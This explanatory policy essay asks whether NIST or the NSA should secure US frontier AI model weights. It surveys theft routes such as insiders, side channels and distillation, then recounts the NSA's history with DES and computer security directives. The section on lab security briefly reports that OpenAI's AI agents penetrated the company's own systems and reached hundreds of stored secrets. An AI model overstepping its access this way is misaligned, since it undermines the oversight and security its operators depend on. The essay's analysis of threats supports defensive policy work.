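# Civilian or intelligence agency: who should secure frontier AI model weights in the United States

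## What has to be protected, and which agencies could do it

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A few US companies, the frontier labs, train the most capable models and store the weights as files on computers they own or rent. Anyone who copies these files can run the model, so they are a target for foreign intelligence services. The United States has not decided which agency should write and enforce the labs' security rules for these files. One candidate is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department that publishes technical standards. Another is the National Security Agency (NSA), a defence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified government systems.

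Congress faced a similar choice before frontier AI existed, and in the Computer Security Act of 1987 it favoured the civilian body for ordinary government computers. An executive order of June 2026, however, gave the NSA a more central role in AI policy.

### A file that nobody can take back

Training a frontier model takes specialised chips, vast amounts of data and years of research. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the policy research organisation RAND that gave the debate much of its vocabulary, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only to pay for the computers to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into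 which the weights fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

A lab that sells access over the internet can watch what customers ask, refuse some requests and close accounts. It has none of these controls over a copy on someone else's machine, and whoever holds that copy can retrain the model until it no longer refuses any request. They can also pass on further copies, so even a successful raid on one data centre could leave others in use. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

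Labs can lose know-how as well as weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND sequel, that a stolen weight file gives an adversary a working model at once, whereas a stolen training method helps only someone with the chips and engineers to apply it. The method may be worth more in the long run, since it improves every later model, and someone can reveal it in a conversation. Weights are easier to protect with security rules because they are large files kept in known places.

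In distillation, a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The rival ends up with an imitation without taking the weights. Anthropic's warnings about the Chinese lab DeepSeek concern this practice. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that a flaw at OpenAI let researchers move records of a model's reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks because it studied mimicry as well as copying. Storing the weights more securely does nothing to prevent distillation, so a lab has to limit and monitor its customers instead.

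### How a thief would get in

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of frontier labs, and listed 38 methods of attack in nine groups. Many exploit software flaws, either ones that a company has been slow to patch or "zero-days", which the software's maker does not yet know about. Attackers also steal passwords or find a second copy of the weights on a less protected server.

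Insiders may already have the access that an outsider would have to gain. A foreign service can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a serious danger but disagreed about the remedy. Some held that no lab could secure its weights unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

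An attacker can bypass a lab's own software and staff by corrupting the code, cloud services or hardware it gets from other companies. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, relays a warning from the consultancy Gladstone AI that Chinese-made data-centre parts could contain hidden means of access, and that labs have no other source for some parts.

Physical access can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. Some attacks only require being near the equipment, because it gives off electrical and acoustic signals. Gladstone described one in which hackers reconstructed the architecture of a small model from its power consumption. That is far less than copying a frontier model's weights, but most corporate security teams don't prepare for such methods.

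Spending money to block one route of attack does not make up for neglecting another. This complicates the choice of agency, because expertise in software, espionage and building security sits in different parts of government. RAND's experts largely agreed about what criminals can do but disagreed about what states can do. Many of those with national security backgrounds said that the public never hears of most operations by the best-equipped states. A civilian agency writing standards from public sources would therefore have the least information about the most dangerous attackers.

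### Five levels of security, and where the labs are

RAND sorted defences into five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
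| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying difficult, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Hardware limits on the rate at which data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

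RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart its attackers, but uses weaker wording for SL5, the highest level, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

The output limit at SL4 takes advantage of the weights' large file size to slow theft. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware releases at most one megabyte per second, a complete copy takes about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it was very useful and cheap, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would hurt legitimate customers.

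RAND draws on civilian documents for its lower security levels. It cites guidance on network access from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency in the Department of Homeland Security. It also cites NIST's secure software framework at SL2 and NIST SP 800-171, on protecting sensitive information, at SL3. At SL4 it asks for the strictest tier of FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, but also for a security team with experience of intelligence agencies. At SL5 it asks for protection equivalent to that of Top Secret intelligence. RAND judged in 2024 that labs could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from the national security agencies. The case for the NSA is therefore much stronger if the goal is SL5 rather than SL3.

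No lab has published an independent measurement of its security level, so the evidence consists of estimates and company claims. In the talk *Security*, the security researcher Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier companies slightly higher, at roughly SL3. Anthropic, quoted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, claims that it is "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights, including those of organised cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams, which are SL3 attackers.

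Gladstone's report of April 2025 was much harsher, and Arnold quotes its comparison of the labs to Swiss cheese. In August 2026, International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* reported that OpenAI's AI agents had penetrated the company's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. None of these accounts describes a lab that could withstand an attack by a determined state. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's first author, wrote in a plan for the Institute for Progress (IFP) that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier system and defend it against the most capable states.

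### Four tasks that the debate merges

Labs have a commercial incentive to guard their weights, and opponents of regulation base their argument on it. Nevo argues that this incentive is not enough, because a lab bears only part of the harm a theft would cause and because a lab that spends heavily on security loses ground to competitors that do not. If the government steps in, it has four separate tasks to assign.

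Somebody has to write the standard for what a lab must do to protect a given model. This takes technical knowledge, and the thousands of engineers who have to apply the standard must be able to read and criticise it. Somebody has to check compliance, which means entering buildings, reading confidential designs and attempting break-ins. At present the labs mostly vouch for themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary. Punishing a breach requires legal power over the company and a procedure for contesting the penalty. Somebody also has to pass on threat intelligence, such as a warning that a foreign service has approached an employee. The agency needs secret sources to gather this intelligence,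 and the lab needs staff with the clearance to receive it.

One agency does not have to do all four. Defence contractors already work under a divided system. NIST writes SP 800-171 but does not enforce it, and the Defense Department puts it into contracts and runs a certification scheme to check that contractors comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar separation within intelligence work. It argues that agencies may have to withhold a report that would expose a source, but can still teach labs what they have learned from running their own secure facilities.

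Testing what a model can do is different from securing its weights, although officials often discuss both under the heading of security. A test may show that a model could help someone build a weapon, and so that its weights deserve strong protection, but it doesn't check how well they are protected. In 2026, NIST's AI centre made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing and related research, as described in ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

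### The candidates and their present powers

That centre is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*), so CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center.

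| Body | Mission | What it may demand of a private lab today |
|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISI | Technical standards; tests of AI models | Nothing. Companies adopt the standards and agree to the tests voluntarily. |
| CISA | Civilian cyber defence; warnings and advice to companies | Very little. It has a narrow subpoena power to identify the owner of a vulnerable system tied to critical infrastructure. |
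| Commerce's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security | Control of sensitive goods and technology leaving the country | A licence before a controlled export, including a release to a foreign national inside the United States. It has no general rule on how to store weights. |
| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons and the national laboratories | Nothing on weights. Its security rules bind its own laboratories and contractors. |
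| NSA | Foreign signals intelligence; security of national security systems, the government computers used for intelligence, military or classified work | Nothing from a lab as such. Its requirements can reach a lab that does classified or defence work under contract. |
| Director of National Intelligence | Coordination of the intelligence agencies | Nothing. The office directs agencies, not companies. |

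The export office has the only strong power in the table, and it used that power in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, even to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This kind of letter, known as an "is informed" letter, binds a company immediately, without the public comment period of ordinary rulemaking, as Lawfare explains. Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from all users. The department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

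The office has a better legal basis for controlling weights than for controlling ordinary use of a model. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that the law covered what Commerce tried to control, since a customer who sends a question and gets an answer never receives the model. Giving someone the weights, by contrast, probably does count as releasing technology. But the office no longer enforces a general control on weights. A Biden-era rule put them on the control list, the Trump administration announced its repeal in May 2025, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes the entry as unenforced. Export law also forbids transfers but doesn't specify how a company should prevent theft, although the office can attach conditions to a licence.

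In this episode, power and expertise also sat in different parts of the same department. S&P Global reported that when questioners pressed Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export office, on whether his staff had analysed the models, he answered that assessment was CAISI's responsibility. CAISI's expertise is mainly in what models can do. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes the centre's work as guidelines, voluntary standards, voluntary agreements and unclassified tests. Civilian status also does not guarantee distance from politics. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

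The Energy Department has long experience with contractors who guard nuclear secrets, and Nevo proposes that it or the Defense Department lead the building of government-owned SL5 data centres. Its current work with the labs is also testing, and CSET notes that the department's nuclear security agency examines Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

### The NSA's double mission

The NSA's field is cryptology, which the agency described in an October press release as covering both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity (NSA, 2026). Some of its staff break into other countries' communications and computers, and others work to keep foreign states out of American ones. A 2026 reorganisation keeps both functions. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the centres would cover cybersecurity, AI, China, combat support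 and global intelligence, and that the global intelligence centre would probably house the agency's elite hacking unit.

Each half of NSA's work helps the other. People who break into guarded networks for a living know which defences would have stopped them, and an intercepted message may reveal a plan against a particular lab. NSA makes this argument itself in *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which promises "a hacker mindset" in defence. However, the centre's declared scope is national security systems and the defence industry, and it works with other companies through partnerships.

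The NSA's defensive and intelligence-gathering halves also have different goals. Suppose an NSA analyst discovers an unknown flaw in software that runs on AI servers worldwide. If the government tells the manufacturer, American labs get a fix, but so does every Chinese data centre that runs the same software. If it keeps quiet, NSA hackers can use the flaw abroad, but the labs remain vulnerable to anyone else who finds it. NIST collects no foreign intelligence, so it wouldn't have this reason to keep the flaw secret. Inspections raise a similar concern, because a lab's computers hold its customers' conversations as well as its weights, and an intelligence agency has uses for both.

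How much this conflict matters depends on the task. If the NSA warns a lab about a foreign spy, the lab can act on the warning or ignore it, and loses little by listening. Adopting an NSA standard is riskier because the lab has to trust that the standard has no backdoor, a hidden weakness known to its makers, and every other lab under that standard takes the same risk.

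## 1973 to 1983: the NSA helps write the first public encryption standard

The first big dispute over whether to trust a standard that the NSA had helped write was about a cipher. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret number, the key, so that only someone who has the key can easily read it. In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), NIST's predecessor, wanted one cipher for all the government's unclassified computer data. The Brooks Act of 1965 gave NBS authority over federal computer standards, but cryptologists were scarce outside the NSA. The National Science Foundation (NSF), another civilian agency, thought that the NSA had the only competent ones in government, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978). NBS therefore asked the NSA to help evaluate the designs that companies submitted.

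### IBM's design and the NSA's part in it

NBS published a call for designs in May 1973, received few replies and tried again in August 1974. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), a history that the NSA declassified with cuts in 2007, describes the agency's role. After the poor response in 1973, the NSA began work on its own cipher. Then a senior NSA official learned that Walter Tuchman's team at IBM was adapting Lucifer, a cipher IBM had supplied to a London bank for its cash dispensers. The NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked with him on the adaptation. IBM submitted a design, and NBS chose it in consultation with the NSA, so the agency helped judge a cipher it had also worked on. NBS published the specification for comment in March 1975, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, and issued it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

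Johnson, the NSA's own historian, records that staff had disagreed about helping NBS at all because the agency's two missions conflicted. One camp held that securing American communications mattered more in the long run than reading an enemy's. The other evidently gave priority to codebreaking, but NSA censors removed most of its argument from Johnson's text. Once the agency had decided to take part, staff debated how to limit the damage. A single influential standard might drive competing ciphers off the market and leave the NSA with fewer to worry about.

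### The shorter key

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. Anyone who intercepts a message can try every key until one produces readable text, and the only defence against this "brute force" attack is to have too many keys to try. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 72 quadrillion, and each bit removed from the key halves the number to try.

The NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56, according to a less heavily censored passage of the NSA history quoted in an encyclopedia article that SolarSPELL hosts. The table shows the average time a code-breaking machine built in 1998 would need to find a key of each length. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) put that time at 4.5 days for a 56-bit key. Dividing or multiplying it by 2^8, or 256, gives the times for 48 and 64 bits.

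| Key length | Possible keys | Average search on the 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits, the NSA's preference | 2.8 × 10^14 | 25 minutes |
| 56 bits, the compromise | 7.2 × 10^16 | 4.5 days |
| 64 bits, IBM's starting point | 1.8 × 10^19 | A little over 3 years |

Experts argued about the 56-bit key before DES became official. At a workshop in August 1976, NBS officials said that their existing computers would need 17,000 years to try every key. Most participants thought that a purpose-built machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build and then take six months to ten years to try every key. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

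Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, were much less reassuring. In 1977 they estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in roughly a day, as O'Reilly's *Breaking DES* reports. Such a machine would have to test about 830 billion keys a second to get through them all in 24 hours. Few criminals could have paid for it, but a large government could. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, quotes the suspicion that followed, that the key was long enough to keep out corporate spies but short enough for the NSA to break. On the scale that RAND later drew up for model weights, a cipher like that would stop criminals but not the best-equipped states.

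Nobody proved the point in public until July 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, finished a machine that cost less than $250,000. EFF announced that the machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a contest message after 56 hours. At that rate it had tried about 1.8 × 10^16 keys, a quarter of the total, so the builders were somewhat lucky. According to EFF's *Cracking DES*, the previous record was 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers.

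### The stronger tables

The other change was to the substitution tables, or S-boxes. DES splits each 64-bit block into halves and mixes them in 16 rounds. In every round it combines one half with part of the key, feeds the result through eight S-boxes and adds the output to the other half. Each S-box replaces six bits with four. The rest of the cipher is so regular that simple algebra would undo it, so the security of DES depends on how well the designers chose the values in the S-boxes.

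IBM filled them in to resist an attack that no academic had yet published. Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, revealed the reasoning two decades later. As Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains, the attacker obtains the encryptions of two messages that differ in a known way. Following either message through the rounds is hopeless, because unknown key bits enter at every step. The difference between the messages is easier to follow. Both meet the same key bits k, and these cancel out:

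(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here ⊕ compares two strings of bits and marks the places where they differ. Only the tables make the difference hard to predict. If a table often turned a given input difference into the same output difference, an attacker could guess how the difference would change through the whole cipher. Message pairs that fitted the guess would then reveal bits of the key. Cryptographers call this attack differential cryptanalysis.

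For any given input difference, a table's 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs. IBM allowed at most eight of these pairs to share an output difference, so a guess at one table's output difference succeeds at most a quarter of the time. If the tables behave independently, guesses about ten of them all succeed at most once in 4^10 (about a million) attempts. Other rules forced the difference to pass through many tables, on average at least 1.6 in each round.

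IBM's team had known of the method since 1974, but the academic world learned of it around 1990 from two Israeli researchers, Biham and Shamir. Their paper *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* showed how to break versions of DES with up to 15 rounds faster than brute force could. Their later attack on all 16 rounds needed about 1.6 × 10^14 messages of the attacker's choosing, each encrypted on a machine that held the secret key. Coppersmith considered that infeasible.

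It is uncertain how much of this strength came from the NSA. Coppersmith credits IBM's designers and mentions only technical advice from the agency, whereas according to the passage in SolarSPELL, the NSA worked closely with IBM to strengthen the tables. The NSA's influence on IBM's decision to keep its design rules secret is clearer. After talks with the agency, IBM withheld the rules because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers. *Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*, by Branstad, Gait and Katzke, dates a second NBS workshop to September 1976. Participants there accepted that DES was sound but complained that they could not assess it fully. Suspicious outsiders thought the unexplained tables might hide a backdoor.

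### What the Senate inquiry found

By 1977 the press was reporting allegations that the NSA had planted a "trapdoor" in DES, forced IBM to shorten the key and harassed academic cryptographers. Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence interviewed people from the NSA, NBS, IBM and the scientific community and examined more than 200 pages of documents. The committee published a summary of the staff's classified study in April 1978.

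The committee cleared the NSA of tampering with the design and of harassing scientists. It also found that the agency had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had "indirectly assisted" with the tables. It concluded that IBM had made all the relevant decisions and thought the key more than adequate for commercial use. The committee declined to settle the argument about brute force, but reported that the overwhelming majority of scientists consulted thought DES safe for at least five to ten years. It noted that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds. The committee also advised NBS to watch for advances in computing that might weaken the standard.

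Later evidence supports the finding on the tables. The published summary disclosed that the NSA had argued for a shorter key, but omitted that the agency had wanted 48 bits. On this record, the NSA did not plant a backdoor, but it did want a weaker cipher than IBM had planned.

Defenders and critics of the NSA have each drawn on the part of this record that suits them. *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) reproduces the agency's answers to a Houston newspaper reporter who asked in 1992 whether it had ever tried to weaken DES. The agency denied this and pointed to the Senate findings, mentioning the verdict on tampering but leaving out the sentence about key size. It also repeated the estimate of five to ten years of safety, although 14 years had passed. Critics saw the lasting harm in how hard DES was to replace. Johnson writes that the NSA proposed a more sophisticated cipher in 1987, but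 the banks had invested heavily in DES equipment and asked for no change. Diffie (1998) expected people to go on using DES for decades because of such investment, even though an open contest to choose its successor was under way.

Outsiders could also judge the change to the key more easily than the change to the tables. Anyone could count the key's bits, and academics objected to its length before the standard took effect. The tables gave good protection for about 15 years before anyone without access to classified research could explain why. If the NSA wrote a rule for securing model weights, the best parts might likewise be those that labs had to take on trust.

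### Sending papers to the NSA before publication

While NBS was settling on DES, academics were inventing their own ciphers. In 1976, Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. Three researchers at MIT soon turned it into a working system, RSA. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break, or learn from the papers that their existing ciphers were weak.

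The NSA had no reliable legal way to stop publication of cryptographic research. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineering society that papers at a forthcoming conference might break arms export rules. The Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. Johnson agrees but adds that Meyer had been pushing the idea inside the agency. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 1978 that using those rules to block private cryptographic research was unconstitutional. The government could also impose secrecy orders on patent applications. George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one for an encryption device and faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed it. Officials withdrew the order after protests.

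Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, first tried legislation. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years, but it did not advance. President Carter moved in the opposite direction with his directive PD-24, which left cryptography for national defence with the NSA but gave the Commerce Department responsibility for protecting other unclassified information. The NSA resisted how Commerce used this role, and the two were still fighting when Carter lost the 1980 election.

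Inman then tried persuasion, much as the NSA did in 2026 when it asked AI labs to pause cryptographic work. After a tense meeting with Berkeley academics, he looked for an intermediary both sides would trust. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, agreed to convene a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980, and the NSF paid for it. The group's nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

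The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. It instead proposed the system that Wallerstein (1982) describes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or follow the recommendations.

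Davida, the only member to dissent, objected that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one. He thought poorly protected businesses were a greater danger to the country than published papers. Hellman, an early critic of DES, voted for the scheme. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get out before it could react, because journals received manuscripts at the same time as the agency did.

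Accounts conflict on how well the scheme worked. Pierce wrote in 1984 that it had failed, citing a 1982 book that said researchers had all but ignored it. But researchers do seem to have used it. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers under the scheme by 1982, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year, and the NSA had raised concerns about two. By January 1988 the total had passed 500, according to Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*. The NSA told her that it had asked for changes in a small number, and at least one researcher had withheld work at its request. Some scientists still found the practice chilling, but she described relations between scientists and the agency as fairly comfortable.

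The scheme faded as the field changed. Wallerstein had warned that it depended on there being only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. By the mid-1980s important results were coming from abroad, and the NSA could no longer count on containing a result by reviewing a manuscript. In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office imposed secrecy on a method of proving identity that Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, had developed with two colleagues in Israel. The three had spent the previous summer lecturing on it in Israel, Europe and the United States. American scientists telephoned the NSA, and within two days the government withdrew the order. Shamir publicly thanked the agency for its help. Three years later he and Biham published differential cryptanalysis, which IBM had kept secret.

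## 1984 to 1988: the NSA is given civilian computers and Congress takes them back

On 17 September 1984 President Reagan replaced Carter's PD-24 with National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which gave the Pentagon and the NSA the lead in securing both classified and unclassified government computers. Members of Congress fought the directive for more than three years, and in January 1988 a new law returned responsibility for securing most unclassified systems to NBS.

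### What the directive gave the NSA

There are two accounts of where NSDD-145 came from. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) repeats the journalist Fred Kaplan's story that Reagan watched *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer, and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether that could really happen. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, quotes an internal NSA memo that EPIC obtained. In it, an assistant to the NSA's director said that the agency had "engineered" the directive and so removed NBS from the work. Both accounts can be true, since the NSA could have used Reagan's question as an opportunity to propose a directive it already wanted.

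The directive, The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), warned that foreign states, terrorists and criminals could intercept messages and break into computers, and that harmless items could reveal secrets once somebody collected enough of them. Agencies had to secure classified systems by whatever means were necessary. They also had to protect "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security, in proportion to the threat. Companies had no such duty for their own information, but the government would encourage and advise them to protect it, and help where appropriate.

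A steering group of Cabinet members, chaired by the president's national security adviser, oversaw the policy. The Commerce Secretary, to whom NBS answered, had no seat on it. Below the steering group, the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee (NTISSC) wrote the operating policies. Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defence, chaired this committee, and the NSA supplied its permanent staff. Twelve of its 22 voting members came from defence or intelligence agencies, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's report on the bill that became law.

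The Defense Secretary carried out the committee's policies through the NSA's director, who acted in the Secretary's name as national manager. The director could "review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipments" for computer and communications security, a formal power the NSA had lacked when it shaped DES by persuasion. The director could also assess the weaknesses of government systems, run a centre to certify products and review every agency's security budget. NBS could still publish computer security standards, but only those that the steering group approved.

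The directive required the NSA to get a department head's consent before examining that department's facilities, and to tell agency heads before monitoring their communications. But it never defined "national security interest", the term that determined how far the whole scheme reached.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, noticed the gap early. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145*, its witness, Reed (1985), called the directive a step in the right direction, because a House subcommittee had complained the year before that nobody was leading on computer security. But Reed could not say how much the directive covered. Read broadly, it might cover the Transportation Department's records on hazardous materials, flight safety data and the Federal Reserve's work on monetary policy. It did nothing for the Social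 Security Administration's earnings records, which were private but had no bearing on national security. In September 1985 Latham assured a House committee that NSDD-145 dealt solely with information affecting national security.

### The Poindexter policy

Thirteen months later, on 29 October 1986, the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy with a much wider definition, which the steering group had approved. *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (Poindexter 1986) defined information as sensitive if its loss or disclosure could harm national security "or other Federal Government interests". Those interests included economic, financial, industrial, agricultural, technological and law enforcement information, as well as the personal and business details that citizens gave to the government. Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of NBS, told Congress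 that the definition covered all data that anyone would spend money on.

The policy was narrower than its reputation. It applied only to federal agencies and their contractors, and each agency head decided which of the agency's information was sensitive. The NSA's director gave guidance on what foreign spies were looking for and helped agencies that asked. EPIC says the policy extended the NSA's authority over non-government computers, but that is true of contractors' systems at most.

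Companies had reason to expect more than the text contained, because defence officials had been talking openly for months about private databases, which let paying customers search newspapers, court rulings or scientific abstracts over a telephone line. One, Dialog, had 80,000 customers, many of them abroad. Schrage (1986) reported in *U.S. Seeking to Limit Access Of Soviets to Computer Data* that the Pentagon was considering licences for access to technical databases, and software that would record what each user searched for. A search that combined "defense electronics" with "phased-array radar" might set off an alert. "If that means putting a monitor on Nexis-type systems, then I'm for it," Latham said. The Air Force had its own plan to move sensitive files out of open databases and restrict foreigners' access to them. The engineers' society IEEE opposed that plan, according to an article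 that Rick Conn passed on to fellow programmers that summer.

The White House neither announced the Poindexter policy nor published it for comment. The first public hint came on 11 November 1986, when a Pentagon official, Diane Fountaine, spoke to the database companies' trade association in New York. Physics Today's *Making waves* reports that Fountaine told the members the only open question was where the controls would go. They asked how they could be expected to turn customers away or police their own systems. Another Pentagon official gave a different account, saying that the policy affected only the department's own databases.

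Mead Data Central ran Lexis, a legal database, and Nexis, a news database. In May 1986 its general counsel told Schrage that the company knew of no government inquiries. Mead later said that a team of Air Force, CIA and FBI officials had visited, asked for its subscribers' names, and asked what it would do if the government imposed restrictions. Mead then removed the unclassified technical data that the government had supplied and dropped the files of the National Technical Information Service, a Commerce Department office that distributes federal research reports, though no law or order required it to. The FBI also asked librarians to report foreign readers. The text of the Poindexter policy did not provide for such visits, but the people who received them probably saw them as part of it.

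### The case against military control

Two Democrats led the opposition in the House. Jack Brooks of Texas chaired the Government Operations Committee and had written the Brooks Act of 1965, which gave NBS its authority over federal computer standards. Dan Glickman of Kansas chaired a science subcommittee that had been holding hearings on computer crime since 1983. In June 1985 Glickman introduced a bill to make NBS the centre for computer security research and training. It failed in 1986 under an expedited procedure that required a two-thirds majority. In January 1987 he introduced a stronger version, H.R. 145.

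Brooks objected to the military character of the new structure. He told Glickman's subcommittee that the NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". An agency with that habit would control information on farming, banking and public health. The government had collected most of this information for civilian purposes, and the public had a right to see much of it. *In rough waters. White House cancels controls on databases* (Physics Today, 1987) quotes Brooks as calling the two directives an unprecedented expansion of military influence in American society.

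A second complaint concerned the separation of powers. Congress had by statute put NBS and the Commerce Department in charge of computer standards, and had given general oversight to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. NSDD-145 gave other officials authority over the same areas without congressional approval. A GAO lawyer told the subcommittee that nobody could say with confidence what an agency should do if the two sets of officials gave it conflicting instructions. Glickman pointed out that an ordinary regulation must go through public notice and comment, but the same text issued as a national security directive may avoid both that process and congressional oversight.

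Accounts differed on how secretive the process had been. Richard Kusserow, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, testified that he had neither seen NSDD-145 nor had any part in it. Robert Conley, who had worked on the directive at the Treasury, answered that all agencies had been invited to the meetings and that the review had taken nearly a year. The complaint about secrecy is stronger against the Poindexter policy, because the people it affected learned of it from a conference speech.

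Witnesses from outside government worried mostly about access to information. Jack Simpson, Mead's president, saw no reason why information that anyone could read on paper should become more dangerous once typed into a computer. The IEEE's witness argued that American industry depended on the free exchange of unclassified research. Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union added that the NSA had no public charter, so a citizen refused information would have no way to overturn the decision. The NSA had also said that it would stop certifying DES after 1988, and BankAmerica's communications security manager blamed the uncertainty for slowing the protection of electronic payments.

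### The administration's reply

Latham and General William Odom, the NSA's director, argued that civilian agencies needed help and that the NSA was the body able to give it. The evidence that they needed help was strong. In 1985 GAO had surveyed 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies and found every one of them vulnerable. Only five had some element of physical, technical and administrative protection, and only two had adequate staff training. In 1987 GAO looked at nine systems under development and found that eight of the agencies responsible had done no risk analysis.

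Even witnesses who favoured the bill acknowledged that the NSA had advantages over NBS. Kammer said that the NSA had technical skills that NBS lacked and was unlikely to acquire. David Pronko, whose company sold encryption equipment to military and private customers, found the NSA more methodical about communications security and NBS rather laissez-faire.

But most of the failures that GAO found had little to do with espionage. Agencies left passwords unchanged for long periods and had nobody clearly in charge. Surveys by the American Bar Association and by Kusserow's office found that the people who abused government computers were often insiders, many of whom had noticed how weak the controls were. Fixing these problems required management and training more than secret knowledge of Soviet methods, which weakened the argument that only the NSA could fix them.

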